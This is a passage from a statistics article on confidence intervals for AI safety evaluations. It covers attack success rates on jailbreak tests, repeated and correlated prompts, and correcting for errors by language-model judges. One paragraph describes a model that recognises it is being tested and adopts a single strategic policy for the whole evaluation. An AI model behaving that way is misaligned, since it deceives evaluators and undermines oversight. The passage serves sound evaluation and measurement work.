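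George Casella, another commentator on the paper, objects that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" He thinks any method based on a simple formula is bound to have flaws, and that statisticians should instead use a computer to find short intervals whose coverage never falls below 95%. Particle physicists have traditionally agreed that coverage should not fall below the stated level, and Cousins and colleagues reserve the term "confidence interval" for methods that meet this standard.

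Corcoran and Mehta question the idea that covering the true rate too often is as bad as covering it too rarely. They argue that anyone hiring a fortune teller would prefer one whose record is better than advertised. To see how much length a coverage guarantee adds, they also compared the average lengths of intervals for 25 trials at each true rate. Intervals from likelihood-ratio ordering were shorter than Wilson intervals for true rates below 10% or above 90%, and shorter than Agresti-Coull intervals for rates below 20% or above 80%. Jeffreys intervals were shorter than the likelihood-ratio intervals at every true rate, but by at most 2.5 percentage points, at a true rate of 50%.

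That result weakens the case for approximate methods in safety testing, where the rates of interest are near 0% and 100%. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than necessary, but not every method that guarantees coverage has this problem.

Bowyer and colleagues agree with Brown and colleagues that Clopper-Pearson intervals are too wide, and they recommend Wilson or uniform-prior intervals for language-model evaluations. Their main evidence is average coverage in simulations where the true rates are drawn from a uniform distribution. The uniform-prior interval is certain to do well on this test, because when the true rates follow the prior, a 95% credible interval contains the true rate in exactly 95% of cases on average, whatever the sample size.

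They also ran harder tests, some with true rates drawn from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. In those tests, the uniform-prior intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew. Other tests fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%. None of these is close enough to 100% to reach the deepest dip in coverage, which for 20 trials lies just above 99.1%. An evaluator who expects an attack to work less than 1% of the time can't infer from these averages that the interval will contain the true rate 95% of the time.

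### A dissent within particle physics

Some physicists accept intervals without guaranteed coverage. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (Dembinski and Schmelling, 2021) recommends the Wilson interval for measuring how often a detector registers a particle, and Clopper-Pearson only when it is essential to be conservative.

Their argument starts from how physicists read charts. A detector's efficiency often depends on another quantity, such as a particle's energy, so physicists divide the data into ranges of that quantity and plot an efficiency with a 68% error bar for each range. They then draw a theoretical curve through the chart. If the theory is right, about two-thirds of the bars should touch the curve. Clopper-Pearson bars are too long, so more than two-thirds will touch a correct curve, and a reader who expects two-thirds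 will misjudge how well the theory fits. The same applies when a curve is fitted to a chart of a model's success rate against task length.

Dembinski and Schmelling compared the methods by average coverage and disqualified any method whose 68% intervals had zero coverage for some combination of true rate and sample size. The Jeffreys interval had the best average coverage, but this rule disqualified it and the other Bayesian method. The Wilson interval was not disqualified, and its average coverage was only slightly above 68%. It also performed well when the number of trials varied at random, as happens when an experiment runs for a fixed time.

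Equal tails are enough to cause zero coverage. With 20 trials and a uniform prior, the equal-tailed 68% interval starts at 0.8% after no successes and at 3.4% after one, so if the true rate is 0.5%, no possible count gives an interval that contains it. Moving the lower end to zero when there are no successes prevents this, which is why Brown and colleagues introduced their adjustment. The zero-coverage finding is therefore a strong argument against using equal tails when there are no successes, but a weak one against Bayesian intervals in general. The last two lines of the code above use equal tails, so the adjustment has to be made by hand when k = 0.

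Cousins and colleagues consider the Wilson interval useful for hand calculations and quick estimates, but they choose a different one when approximate coverage is enough. Dembinski and Schmelling also write that Cousins and colleagues recommended the Wilson interval for cases where being conservative is not the main goal, which overstates the agreement.

### Which error is worse when the rate measures a danger?

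An interval that is too high and one that is too low reduce coverage equally. Cousins and colleagues relay the statistician Tony Cai's warning that some methods look good in two-sided comparisons only because errors in the two tails cancel. For an attack success rate, an interval entirely above the true rate may lead to extra testing or a delayed release. An interval entirely below it is more dangerous, because the developer may release the model with a weakness that the evaluation should have revealed.

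When the true success rate is low, the Wilson interval can miss it only by being too high, which is the less dangerous error. If the true rate is 0.8%, this happens in 14.8% of 20-trial evaluations, whenever at least one attack succeeds. The interval is never too low when the true rate is below 16.1%, its upper end for zero successes. Just above 16.1%, it is too low in 3.0% of evaluations, slightly more than the usual 2.5%.

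The likelihood and Jeffreys intervals have better coverage than the Wilson interval at true rates of 0.8% and 5%, but at somewhat higher rates they more often make the dangerous error of being too low. At a true rate of 10%, the likelihood interval is too low in 12.2% of evaluations. At 12%, the Jeffreys interval is too low in 7.8% and too high in 2.6%. A tester who chose a method by its coverage at a true rate of 5% would therefore pick the wrong one for this purpose.

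The same reasoning applies to rates that should be high, such as the share of harmful requests that a monitor catches. If the monitor catches 20 of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. The dangerous error here is an interval that lies entirely above the true rate. When the true rate is above 76.4%, this error occurs in at most 3.0% of evaluations.

The Wilson interval is less suitable for claiming that a success rate is at least some value. Suppose a team sees one success in 20 attempts and uses the interval's lower end to report that the attack works at least 0.9% of the time. If the true rate were just below 0.9%, about 16% of such evaluations would produce at least one success and so support a false claim. The Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 0.1% and limits the chance of a false claim to 2.5%.

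Clopper-Pearson also limits the error on the dangerous side to 2.5%. Its upper end for 0 of 20 is only 0.7 percentage points higher than Wilson's, and for zero successes in 46 or more trials it is lower. A developer that uses a single attack success rate to decide on a release can therefore get this guarantee with almost no increase in the interval's width. The Wilson interval is good enough for a chart of many rates.

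## What if the same prompt is tried many times, or prompts resemble each other?

Every interval so far assumes that trials are independent and share one success rate. Safety evaluations often break both assumptions, because a tester with only a few dozen prompts can easily run each one several times. Attempts at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 attempts can carry much less information than 200 independent trials. An asymmetric interval doesn't correct for this if its formula still counts all 200 attempts as independent.

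### Ten successes on one prompt

Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts ten times each, and one prompt works all ten times while the other 19 never work. The observed rate is 10 of 200, or 5%, and the Wilson interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. This interval overstates the precision of the measurement, because the tester has found only one vulnerable prompt among 20. The observed rate for 1 of 20 is also 5%, but its Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%.

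Repeating each prompt more times makes the problem worse. With 100 attempts per prompt and the same pattern, the count would be 100 of 2,000 and the interval would narrow to 4.1%–6.0%, although the tester would still have tried only 20 prompts.

Suppose 5% of all prompts of this kind always work and the rest never do. If none of the 20 sampled prompts is vulnerable, the narrow 200-attempt interval ends at 1.9%, and if two are, it starts at 6.6%. It contains the true rate of 5% only when the sample includes exactly one vulnerable prompt, which has a binomial probability of 38%. The Clopper-Pearson interval also has 38% coverage here, because its guarantee requires the 200 attempts to follow the binomial model. If the tester counts each prompt as one trial, Clopper-Pearson covers the true rate 98.4% of the time and Wilson 92.5%.

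The example is extreme. If the ten successes had come from ten different prompts, the data would show no sign that attempts at the same prompt tend to have similar outcomes, and 10 of 200 would be a reasonable summary.

### The effective sample size

Real evaluations usually fall between these two cases, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures where. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if all prompts have the same success rate and 1 if each prompt either always works or never does.

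Consider m attempts at one prompt. Their outcomes add m × p(1 − p) to the variance of the success count, as in the binomial model. Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of attempts adds another ρ × p(1 − p), because the two outcomes tend to agree. Dividing the total by the binomial variance gives the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the effective sample size is n/D. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people in each neighbourhood. The table applies it to 20 prompts with ten attempts each and an observed rate of 5%.

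| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 2.2% to 11.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 62 | 1.7% to 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 1.3% to 17.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.9% to 23.6% |

Published correlations vary. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, ran each prompt about 20 times and found a correlation of 0.26, so its 2,400 responses carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested eight variants of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, using the same 350 prompts under three guardrail settings. The correlation was 0.17, which made its 8,830 responses equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the paper warns that its 95% intervals are roughly 2.3 times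 too narrow.

Results on different prompts can be correlated when the prompts resemble each other. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and a model that gets one of them right usually gets the others right too. The correlation is about 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40. Accounting for this widens the error bar on a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. A safety tester who writes 200 prompts by rewording 20 requests has the same problem, and should group the results by request.

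The same calculation works for the browser test of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards and with thinking on, where 11 of the 129 scenarios produced all of the roughly 48 successes. Even if those 11 scenarios shared the successes equally, the correlation would be about 0.35 and the design effect about 4.2. The 1,290 attempts would then give only as much information as about 310 independent ones, and the Wilson interval would widen from 2.8%–4.9% to 2.1%–6.5%. A less even split would lower the effective number of attempts further.

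However many times a tester repeats one prompt, the attempts provide no more information than 1/ρ independent attempts would, where ρ is the correlation between repeated attempts. If ρ is 0.25, the limit is four. Repeated ratings by an AI judge can be even more redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item on one benchmark provided as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

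New prompts add more information than repeats. Anglin gives an example with 400 texts, a success rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.1 between texts by the same writer. The error bar is ±4.3 points with 10 texts from each of 40 writers, and ±9.3 points with 50 texts from each of 8 writers. Repeats can still be worthwhile if writing a prompt costs far more than running it.

The formula needs a value for ρ, and a small evaluation gives a poor estimate of it. If every attempt fails, ρ cannot be estimated from the data at all. The tester can then use a value from a similar evaluation, or assume the worst case of ρ = 1 and take the number of prompts as the sample size.

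### These prompts, or prompts of this kind?

The correlation widens the error bar only if the tester wants the rate on all prompts of this kind, rather than just these 20.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set "generalized accuracy". They use these terms in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, publication AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

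For the rate on a fixed set of prompts, the binomial formula exaggerates the uncertainty. If V is the variance of the success rates between prompts, the observed rate varies between reruns with variance

[p(1 − p) − V]/n

where p is the average rate. In the 20-prompt example, if one prompt always works and the others never do, V equals p(1 − p), and every rerun gives exactly 10 of 200. The interval of 2.7% to 9.0% is then wider than necessary for these 20 prompts, although it is much too narrow for prompts of this kind.

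NIST's comparison of methods shows a similar pattern. Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, includes a chart of the widths of 95% intervals for GPQA-Diamond. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than a method that treats the questions as fixed. The usual method is valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated trials of each question allow narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

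The shortest intervals for generalized accuracy came from generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, such a model gives each question its own log-odds of success,

ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = β + uⱼ

where β is the overall level and uⱼ is the easiness of question j. The uⱼ follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the fit estimates its width along with β. Averaging the success probability over that bell curve gives the generalized accuracy. The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which NIST says evaluators can partly check against the data.

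Mixed models also separate variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions, which an average score doesn't show. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic problems, results on the table problems were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. Repeating a table question therefore adds less information about the task than repeating a logic question.

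Safety evaluations need both targets. When a developer reruns a fixed set of attacks after each update to check that old weaknesses have not returned, the target is the success rate on those attacks. A claim about how well a model resists misuse is about prompts that attackers have not yet written, so its error bar must account for the choice of prompts. Even then, the result applies only to prompts like the tested ones, and real attackers may write different ones.

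### Clustered standard errors with few prompts

Evan Miller's paper on error bars recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The calculation takes each question's deviation from the overall average score, adds up the deviations in each group, squares each group's total, and sums the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum divided by the number of questions. This method doesn't require a separate estimate of the correlation between questions in a group.

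In the example with 20 prompts, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with clustering and 1.5 points without it. The clustered 95% interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, the same as the Wald interval for 1 success in 20 trials. Clustering corrects the sample size, but the interval still has the Wald interval's faults, including zero width when there are no successes.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated evaluations. They gave each simulated model an overall success rate, then drew a separate rate for each group of questions from a beta distribution centred on it. The group rates often differed widely, with a median within-group correlation of about 0.59. In small datasets, intervals from clustered standard errors contained the overall rate too rarely, as did intervals from methods that ignored the groups. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had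 the right coverage at every sample size.

The comparison favours the Bayesian method because the simulation drew its data from the same model and priors that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also ran tests with mismatched priors, and Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of methods based on the central limit theorem.

They also wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. Survey statisticians had published one in 1998, and Anglin adapts it for text classification. It reduces the effective sample size further, because the correlation is estimated from a limited number of groups, and then puts the result into the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula. To make the reduction, it multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the 95% multiplier from the t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups.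 For 20 prompts, t is 2.09, so an effective sample size of 20 becomes 17.5, and the Wilson interval for an observed rate of 5% becomes 0.8% to 25.4%.

Anglin simulated samples of 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a true rate of 90% and a correlation of about 0.11. An Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the grouping contained the true rate about 65% of the time. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and the further reduction raised it to 94.7%. With one invented success and one invented failure added, a bootstrap that resampled people with all their texts reached 91.7%, and one that also resampled texts within each person reached 94.7%. The simulations did not include rates near 0% or 100%, where the choice of interval matters most.

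### A separate rate for each prompt

The beta-binomial model builds the differences between prompts into the likelihood. It assumes that each prompt has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that attempts at any one prompt are independent. The probability of k successes in m attempts at a prompt is then

P(k) = m! / (k! (m − k)!) × B(a + k, b + m − k) / B(a, b)

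where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average success rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between attempts at the same prompt is 1/(a + b + 1). If a and b are large, all prompts have similar rates and the model approaches the binomial. If they are close to zero, almost every prompt either nearly always works or nearly never does.

A tester can compute a profile-likelihood interval from this model by refitting the correlation at each candidate value of the average rate. In the 20-prompt example, the best-fitting correlation is 1 at every candidate rate, so the likelihood reduces to the one for 1 success in 20 trials, and the 95% interval is 0.3% to 20.2%. Fitting the model gives the right sample size from the data, but the interval has the same weak coverage in small samples as the ordinary likelihood interval.

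Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, extend the model to a mixture of up to four beta distributions, so that it can represent, for example, a benchmark with a cluster of easy tasks and a cluster of hard ones. They tested it on 104 model-benchmark pairs, each with 80 recorded trials per task. From five trials per task, they predicted two measures of repeated success over 60 attempts. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for treating each task's observed rate as its true rate. On mathematics benchmarks with 30 to 53 tasks, the errors were 4.8 to 6.6 points, compared with 12.9 to 14.8. Direct counting did better once the number of trials reached the number of attempts being predicted.

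The selection rule chose a single beta distribution in 95% of the fits, so the ordinary beta-binomial model is enough for most evaluations of this kind.

Tironi and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for 20 models on a mathematics test with 30 tasks. All 60 intervals based on five trials per task contained the result from the full 80 trials. The intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on average, because they allow for the choice of tasks as well as for chance within each task. But the 80-trial results came from the same 30 tasks, so an interval that allows for new tasks should contain those results nearly every time. This is therefore weak evidence about how often the intervals would contain the true success rate for tasks of this kind in general.

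These intervals are also symmetric, at plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and Tironi and colleagues cut them off at 0% and 100%. The formula requires the best-fitting parameters to lie strictly inside their allowed range. In the 20-prompt example, they lie on the edge, at a correlation of 1, so the formula is not justified there. An evaluator with rare successes could keep the beta-binomial model but should calculate the intervals another way.

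### Widening the Wilson interval

Particle physicists also encounter counts that vary more than the binomial model allows. Dembinski and Schmelling adapt the Wilson interval to such counts by changing the variance in its formula, which is normally p(1 − p)/n. When events have different weights, they replace n with an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and add a correction for small samples. The interval for repeated prompts also changes the variance, multiplying it by the design effect D. This is the same as replacing n with n/D and gives the intervals in the table above.

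Another of their formulas handles counts that physicists estimate from a fit instead of observing directly. The fit subtracts background events, which adds a random error to the number of successes and another to the number of failures. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of these errors and the errors are independent, the variance is

p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − p)²σ₁² + p²σ₂²]/n²

The equation for the interval's ends is still quadratic, so it has a closed-form solution. But the added variance is not zero when the rate is 0% or 100%, so the interval can include impossible rates. For 1 success in 20 trials with σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, it runs from −2.4% to 25.6%.

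This second formula does not suit repeated prompts because, when the number of attempts is fixed, each extra success means one fewer failure, so the errors in the two counts can't be independent. The design effect fits better, and its variance shrinks to zero at 0% and 100%, which keeps the interval within that range.

### A jailbreak study with 5,000 pairs

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, studied how much attack success rates change when researchers repeat an evaluation. They tested several jailbreak attacks on five open models and gave every success rate a 95% Wilson interval. They state the sample size as 5,000, from 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. (A seed is the starting number that determines the random choices in one run.)

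Their formula treats the 5,000 pairs of prompt and seed as independent trials. Five runs on the same prompt are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are easier to get past a model's safeguards than others. If the correlation between runs on the same prompt is ρ, the design effect for five runs is 1 + 4ρ. With correlations like those in *Who Gets Named* and *The Granularity Gap*, the intervals should be 1.3 to 1.4 times as wide. In the worst case, they should be 2.2 times as wide.

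With 1,000 prompts, this would hardly matter. At a success rate of 80%, the interval would widen from 78.9%–81.1% to at most 77.4%–82.4%. But when Monteuuis and colleagues explain why one attack's results differed by up to 50 percentage points between seeds, they refer to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", which conflicts with the figure of 1,000. The success rates they quote in the discussion of evaluation settings (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with ten prompts and five seeds, but four rates are too few to establish how many prompts were used.

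The sample size matters far more here than the choice of interval. For 40 successes in 50 trials (10 prompts with five runs each), the Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89%. If the five runs on each prompt always agreed, the effective sample size would be 10, and the interval would run from 49% to 94%. Readers can work out this range if a report states the number of prompts and the number of runs per prompt next to each rate.

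### Correlation that more prompts can't remove

Trials can also share a scaffold, the software that gives an AI agent's model tools and carries out its actions. An evaluation usually runs all its tasks through one or two scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted mixed-effects models to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same under new test conditions. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of model and scaffold combinations, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

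Adding tasks can't close that gap, because it reduces only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Reducing the uncertainty from the choice of scaffold requires testing more scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. An attack success rate has the same limitation if the tester used one scaffold and wants to draw conclusions about the model in general.

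A model that recognises tests could make all the trials depend on each other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts a single strategic policy for the whole evaluation. Every answer then comes from that policy, which limits how much the answers together can reveal about the model. The intraclass correlation would not detect this dependence, because it compares prompts with each other and the policy affects all of them. Detecting it would take evidence from outside the test, such as the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

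## What if the judge mislabels some trials?

Every interval so far assumes that the count of successes is correct. In many evaluations, that count comes from a judge, often another language model, that reads each answer and labels it as a successful or failed attack. Judges make mistakes, and when the true success rate is near 0%, a few false positives can make up most of the apparent successes.

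### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of failures that it flags. If the true success rate is p, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

If attacks work half the time, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3% flags 46.5% of trials, which is close to the true rate. If attacks work 1% of the time, it flags 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. If they never work, it still flags 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows where the bias changes direction. For this judge, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below 23% and too low when it is above that.

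Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978:

p = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 6 of 100 attack attempts as successful. To measure its errors, the tester runs it on a separate calibration set of human-labelled answers, where it flags 3 of 100 failures and 45 of 50 successes. The corrected estimate of the success rate is (6% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), or about 3.4%.

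### Refitting the judge at every candidate rate

The correction subtracts one uncertain number from another, so its error bar has to allow for all three counts. Write s for the sensitivity, f for the false-alarm rate and r for the flagged rate, sp + f(1 − p). Apart from a constant, the joint log-likelihood is

ln L = 6 ln r + 94 ln(1 − r) + 3 ln f + 97 ln(1 − f) + 45 ln s + 5 ln(1 − s)

The tester wants to estimate p, so s and f are nuisance parameters. For each candidate p, a computer finds the values of s and f that maximize ln L. The resulting curve, which depends only on p, is the profile likelihood.

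| Candidate true rate | Refitted false-alarm rate | Refitted sensitivity | Drop in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 90.0% | 0.53 |
| 3.4% | 3.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| 7% | 2.3% | 89.6% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 89.0% | 1.60 |
| 11% | 2.0% | 88.8% | 2.05 |

If no attack works, all six flags are false alarms. The judge has then raised nine false alarms on 200 failures, so the best-fitting false-alarm rate is 4.5%. This rate fits the calibration data reasonably well, and the log-likelihood falls by only 0.53. At a true rate of 10%, we would expect more flags than the judge raised, so the best fit lowers both the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity.

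The usual cutoff for a 95% interval is a drop of 1.92. The curve reaches this cutoff at 10.7% on the upper side and never reaches it on the lower side, so the 95% profile-likelihood interval is 0% to 10.7%.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson interval on the raw count, 6 of 100 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| Likelihood interval, judge's error rates treated as exact | 0% to 10.1% |
| Profile-likelihood interval | 0% to 10.7% |

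The Wilson interval works well for the flagged rate. If we use it for the attack success rate, we rule out a rate of zero, which the data don't justify.

Allowing for uncertainty about the judge adds only 0.6 points to the upper end here, because 100 trials already leave so much uncertainty. With more trials, uncertainty about the judge becomes the main limit on precision. If the tester ran an unlimited number of trials and the judge flagged exactly 6% of them, the same calibration set would still give an interval from 0% to 6.0%. To rule out zero, the tester would need about 200 human-labelled failures instead of 100, with the judge still flagging 3% of them.

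When successes are rare, checking answers by hand often takes less work than correcting for the judge's errors statistically. The tester in this example used 150 human labels, which would have been enough to label all 100 trials. Even checking only the six flagged answers would remove the false alarms, leaving the successes that the judge missed as the only errors. METR's practice of reviewing every flagged run by hand has this advantage. The statistical correction is more useful when there are thousands of trials, or when a calibration set already exists.

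### Checking the coverage

Profiling uses the same large-sample cutoff as the ordinary likelihood interval, which may be inaccurate with few trials, so its coverage needs checking. A simulation can check it at chosen values of the true rate and the judge's two error rates. Cousins suggests starting with the best-fit values, then changing the most important parameters by one or two standard deviations and trying values near a boundary.

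In this example, we can calculate the exact probability of each possible count, which gives the same result as running an unlimited number of toy simulations. The table assumes the sensitivity is known to be 90%, since it matters little at such low rates.

| True rate | False-alarm rate | Profile-likelihood coverage | Coverage of Wilson on the raw count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.45% | 3% | 96% | 75% |
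| 1% | 3% | 97% | 25% |
| 3.45% | 1% | 96% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 98% | 71% |

The raw Wilson interval does well in the third row only because the judge's errors there raise the flagged rate to 4.1%, an increase of 0.6 points that is small compared with the interval's width. With more trials, the interval would do worse in every row because it would narrow around the flagged rate instead of the true rate.

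The profile-likelihood interval does well at all four points, but it isn't guaranteed to do well elsewhere. If the judge almost never raises false alarms, the model reduces to the plain success-rate problem, and the dips in coverage after a count of zero reappear.

### The same problem in a particle detector

Physicists looking for a rare particle decay use the same equation. Their detector's efficiency, the share of real decays it records, corresponds to the judge's sensitivity. The detector also records background events, which the physicists estimate from a nearby region of the data where the decay can't appear, just as the tester estimates false alarms from known failures.

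Rolke, López and Conrad, in *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, apply the profile likelihood to this problem. In one example, the signal region has 8 events and the background region has 15. The background region collects five times as much background as the signal region, so the expected background in the signal region is 3 events. The estimated signal is therefore 5 events, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 12.02.

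They also tested coverage for about 600 combinations of signal and background, with 10,000 simulated experiments each. They set the true efficiency to 85% and estimated it from 100 simulated events. The 90% intervals had good coverage throughout, with only very small shortfalls. Symmetric errors from the curvature of the log-likelihood could cover the true value less than 50% of the time.

The good result depended on some repairs. When either region has no events, Rolke and colleagues calculate the limits for one and two events and extrapolate down to zero. Without this step, one version of their 90% interval contained the true value less than 68% of the time for some true values. They call the repairs "rather ad-hoc" and strongly recommend a new coverage study each time the method is applied to a new problem. That advice also applies to an AI evaluator with a small calibration set, because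 zero counts also occur when fitting success rates.

### When the corrected estimate is negative

Suppose the judge flags only 1 of the 100 attempts. With the same calibration data, the corrected estimate is (1% − 3%) / 87%, or −2.3%. The estimate is negative because the judge raised fewer false alarms than expected, and there were few or no successes to offset the shortfall.

Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, advise against cutting such estimates off at the boundary. They note that a fraction reported as 1.1 ± 0.2 is more informative than a range of 0.9 to 1, even though the true fraction can't exceed 1. For the same reason, a tester should report the −2.3% next to an interval that contains only possible rates. Replacing the estimate with 0% would also bias any later average over many models, because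 it would reduce the low errors but not the high ones.

Rolke and colleagues consider two ways to get the interval. The unbounded method measures the drop in log-likelihood from the peak of the curve, even though the peak lies at a negative rate. The bounded method measures the drop from zero, the possible rate that fits the data best. For 1 flag in 100, the unbounded method gives a 95% interval of 0% to 2.4%, and the bounded method gives 0% to 3.2%. Rolke and colleagues see an argument for the unbounded method because its coverage exceeds the nominal level by less. For an attack success rate, the bounded method is the more cautious choice.

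A low upper limit can also mislead, because it depends partly on how many false alarms happened to occur. Rolke and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the average upper limit that such an experiment would give if there were no signal. They call this the experiment's sensitivity, which is different from a judge's sensitivity. If the actual limit is far below that average, readers can tell that luck played a part.

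Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider mostly use a third approach, called CLs. Suppose the judge's error rates are known exactly and it flags none of the 100 attempts. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, this happens in only 4.8% of evaluations even if no attack ever works. An ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit excludes every true success rate at which the probability of a count this low is below 5%, so here it excludes all rates, including zero. CLs divides the probability of the result at each candidate rate by its probability if no attack ever works, and excludes the candidate only if this ratio is below 5%. The upper limit is then 3.3%, the same as for a judge that never raises false alarms.

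CLs limits are designed to cover the true value more often than their stated confidence level. For a simple count over a known background, they equal Bayesian limits with a uniform prior. Cousins knows of no established foundation for the method in the statistics literature, since it combines two probabilities that statisticians keep separate. The coordinators of the ATLAS and CMS experiments nevertheless decided in 2010 to use CLs for most upper limits, after their physicists failed to agree.

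### How well do corrections for language-model judges work?

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval around the Rogan-Gladen estimate. They add invented successes and failures to each of the three counts, much like the Agresti-Coull shortcut, and then combine the three variances. For the worked example, their formula gives an interval of 0% to 11.6% after cutting off the negative part.

They tested it on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, using 1,000 trials and 200 human labels. Coverage stayed close to 95% over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. The interval around the flagged rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of those 21 rates. They also used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Over 100 random splits of the data for each of six models, coverage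 was 95% to 99%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the Rogan-Gladen estimate with several other methods, including a joint maximum-likelihood fit like the one above and prediction-powered inference, which measures the judge's average error on the human-labelled answers and subtracts it from the flagged rate. The simulations had 2,000 answers, of which humans labelled 1%, 5% or 10%, and true rates from 10% to 90%. All the corrections had roughly the right coverage, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals were often much wider. With a judge that was right only 60% of the time, they were about ten times as wide as those from the best methods.

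Much of this advantage arises because Chen and colleagues' calibration set is a random sample of the answers under evaluation, so the human labels also give direct information about the success rate. In the worked example, the tester deliberately chose 100 failures and 50 successes, so their proportions don't measure how often attacks work. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid for such a set, provided the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the trials under evaluation, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased.

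Neither set of simulations covers the hardest case for safety testing, in which a good judge raises very few false alarms, such as three in 100 answers, or none. The normal approximation is less reliable for such small counts. The simulated false-alarm rates were 20% to 40%, so the judge would flag hundreds of answers even with no real successes, and the approximation works well for counts that large.

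Lee and colleagues also show when a judge isn't worth using. They compare using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate the judge with using them to label trials directly. Even with unlimited judge-labelled trials, a judge that is right 97% of the time on both successes and failures gives a more precise estimate than labelling by hand only if the true rate is between about 3.4% and 96.6%. If the tester does calibrate a judge for rare successes, most labels should go to failures. For the worked example, their rule gives about 130 failures and 20 successes instead of 100 and 50.

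Too few labels can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations by language models, the estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate for one film dataset rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Resampling doesn't always reveal the problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in the judge's two error rates by redrawing them from binomial distributions in each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds. That works for the 3 false alarms in 94 that the study observed. If it had observed none, every redraw would have given a false-alarm rate of zero, just as every bootstrap resample of 0 successes in 20 gives a success rate of zero.

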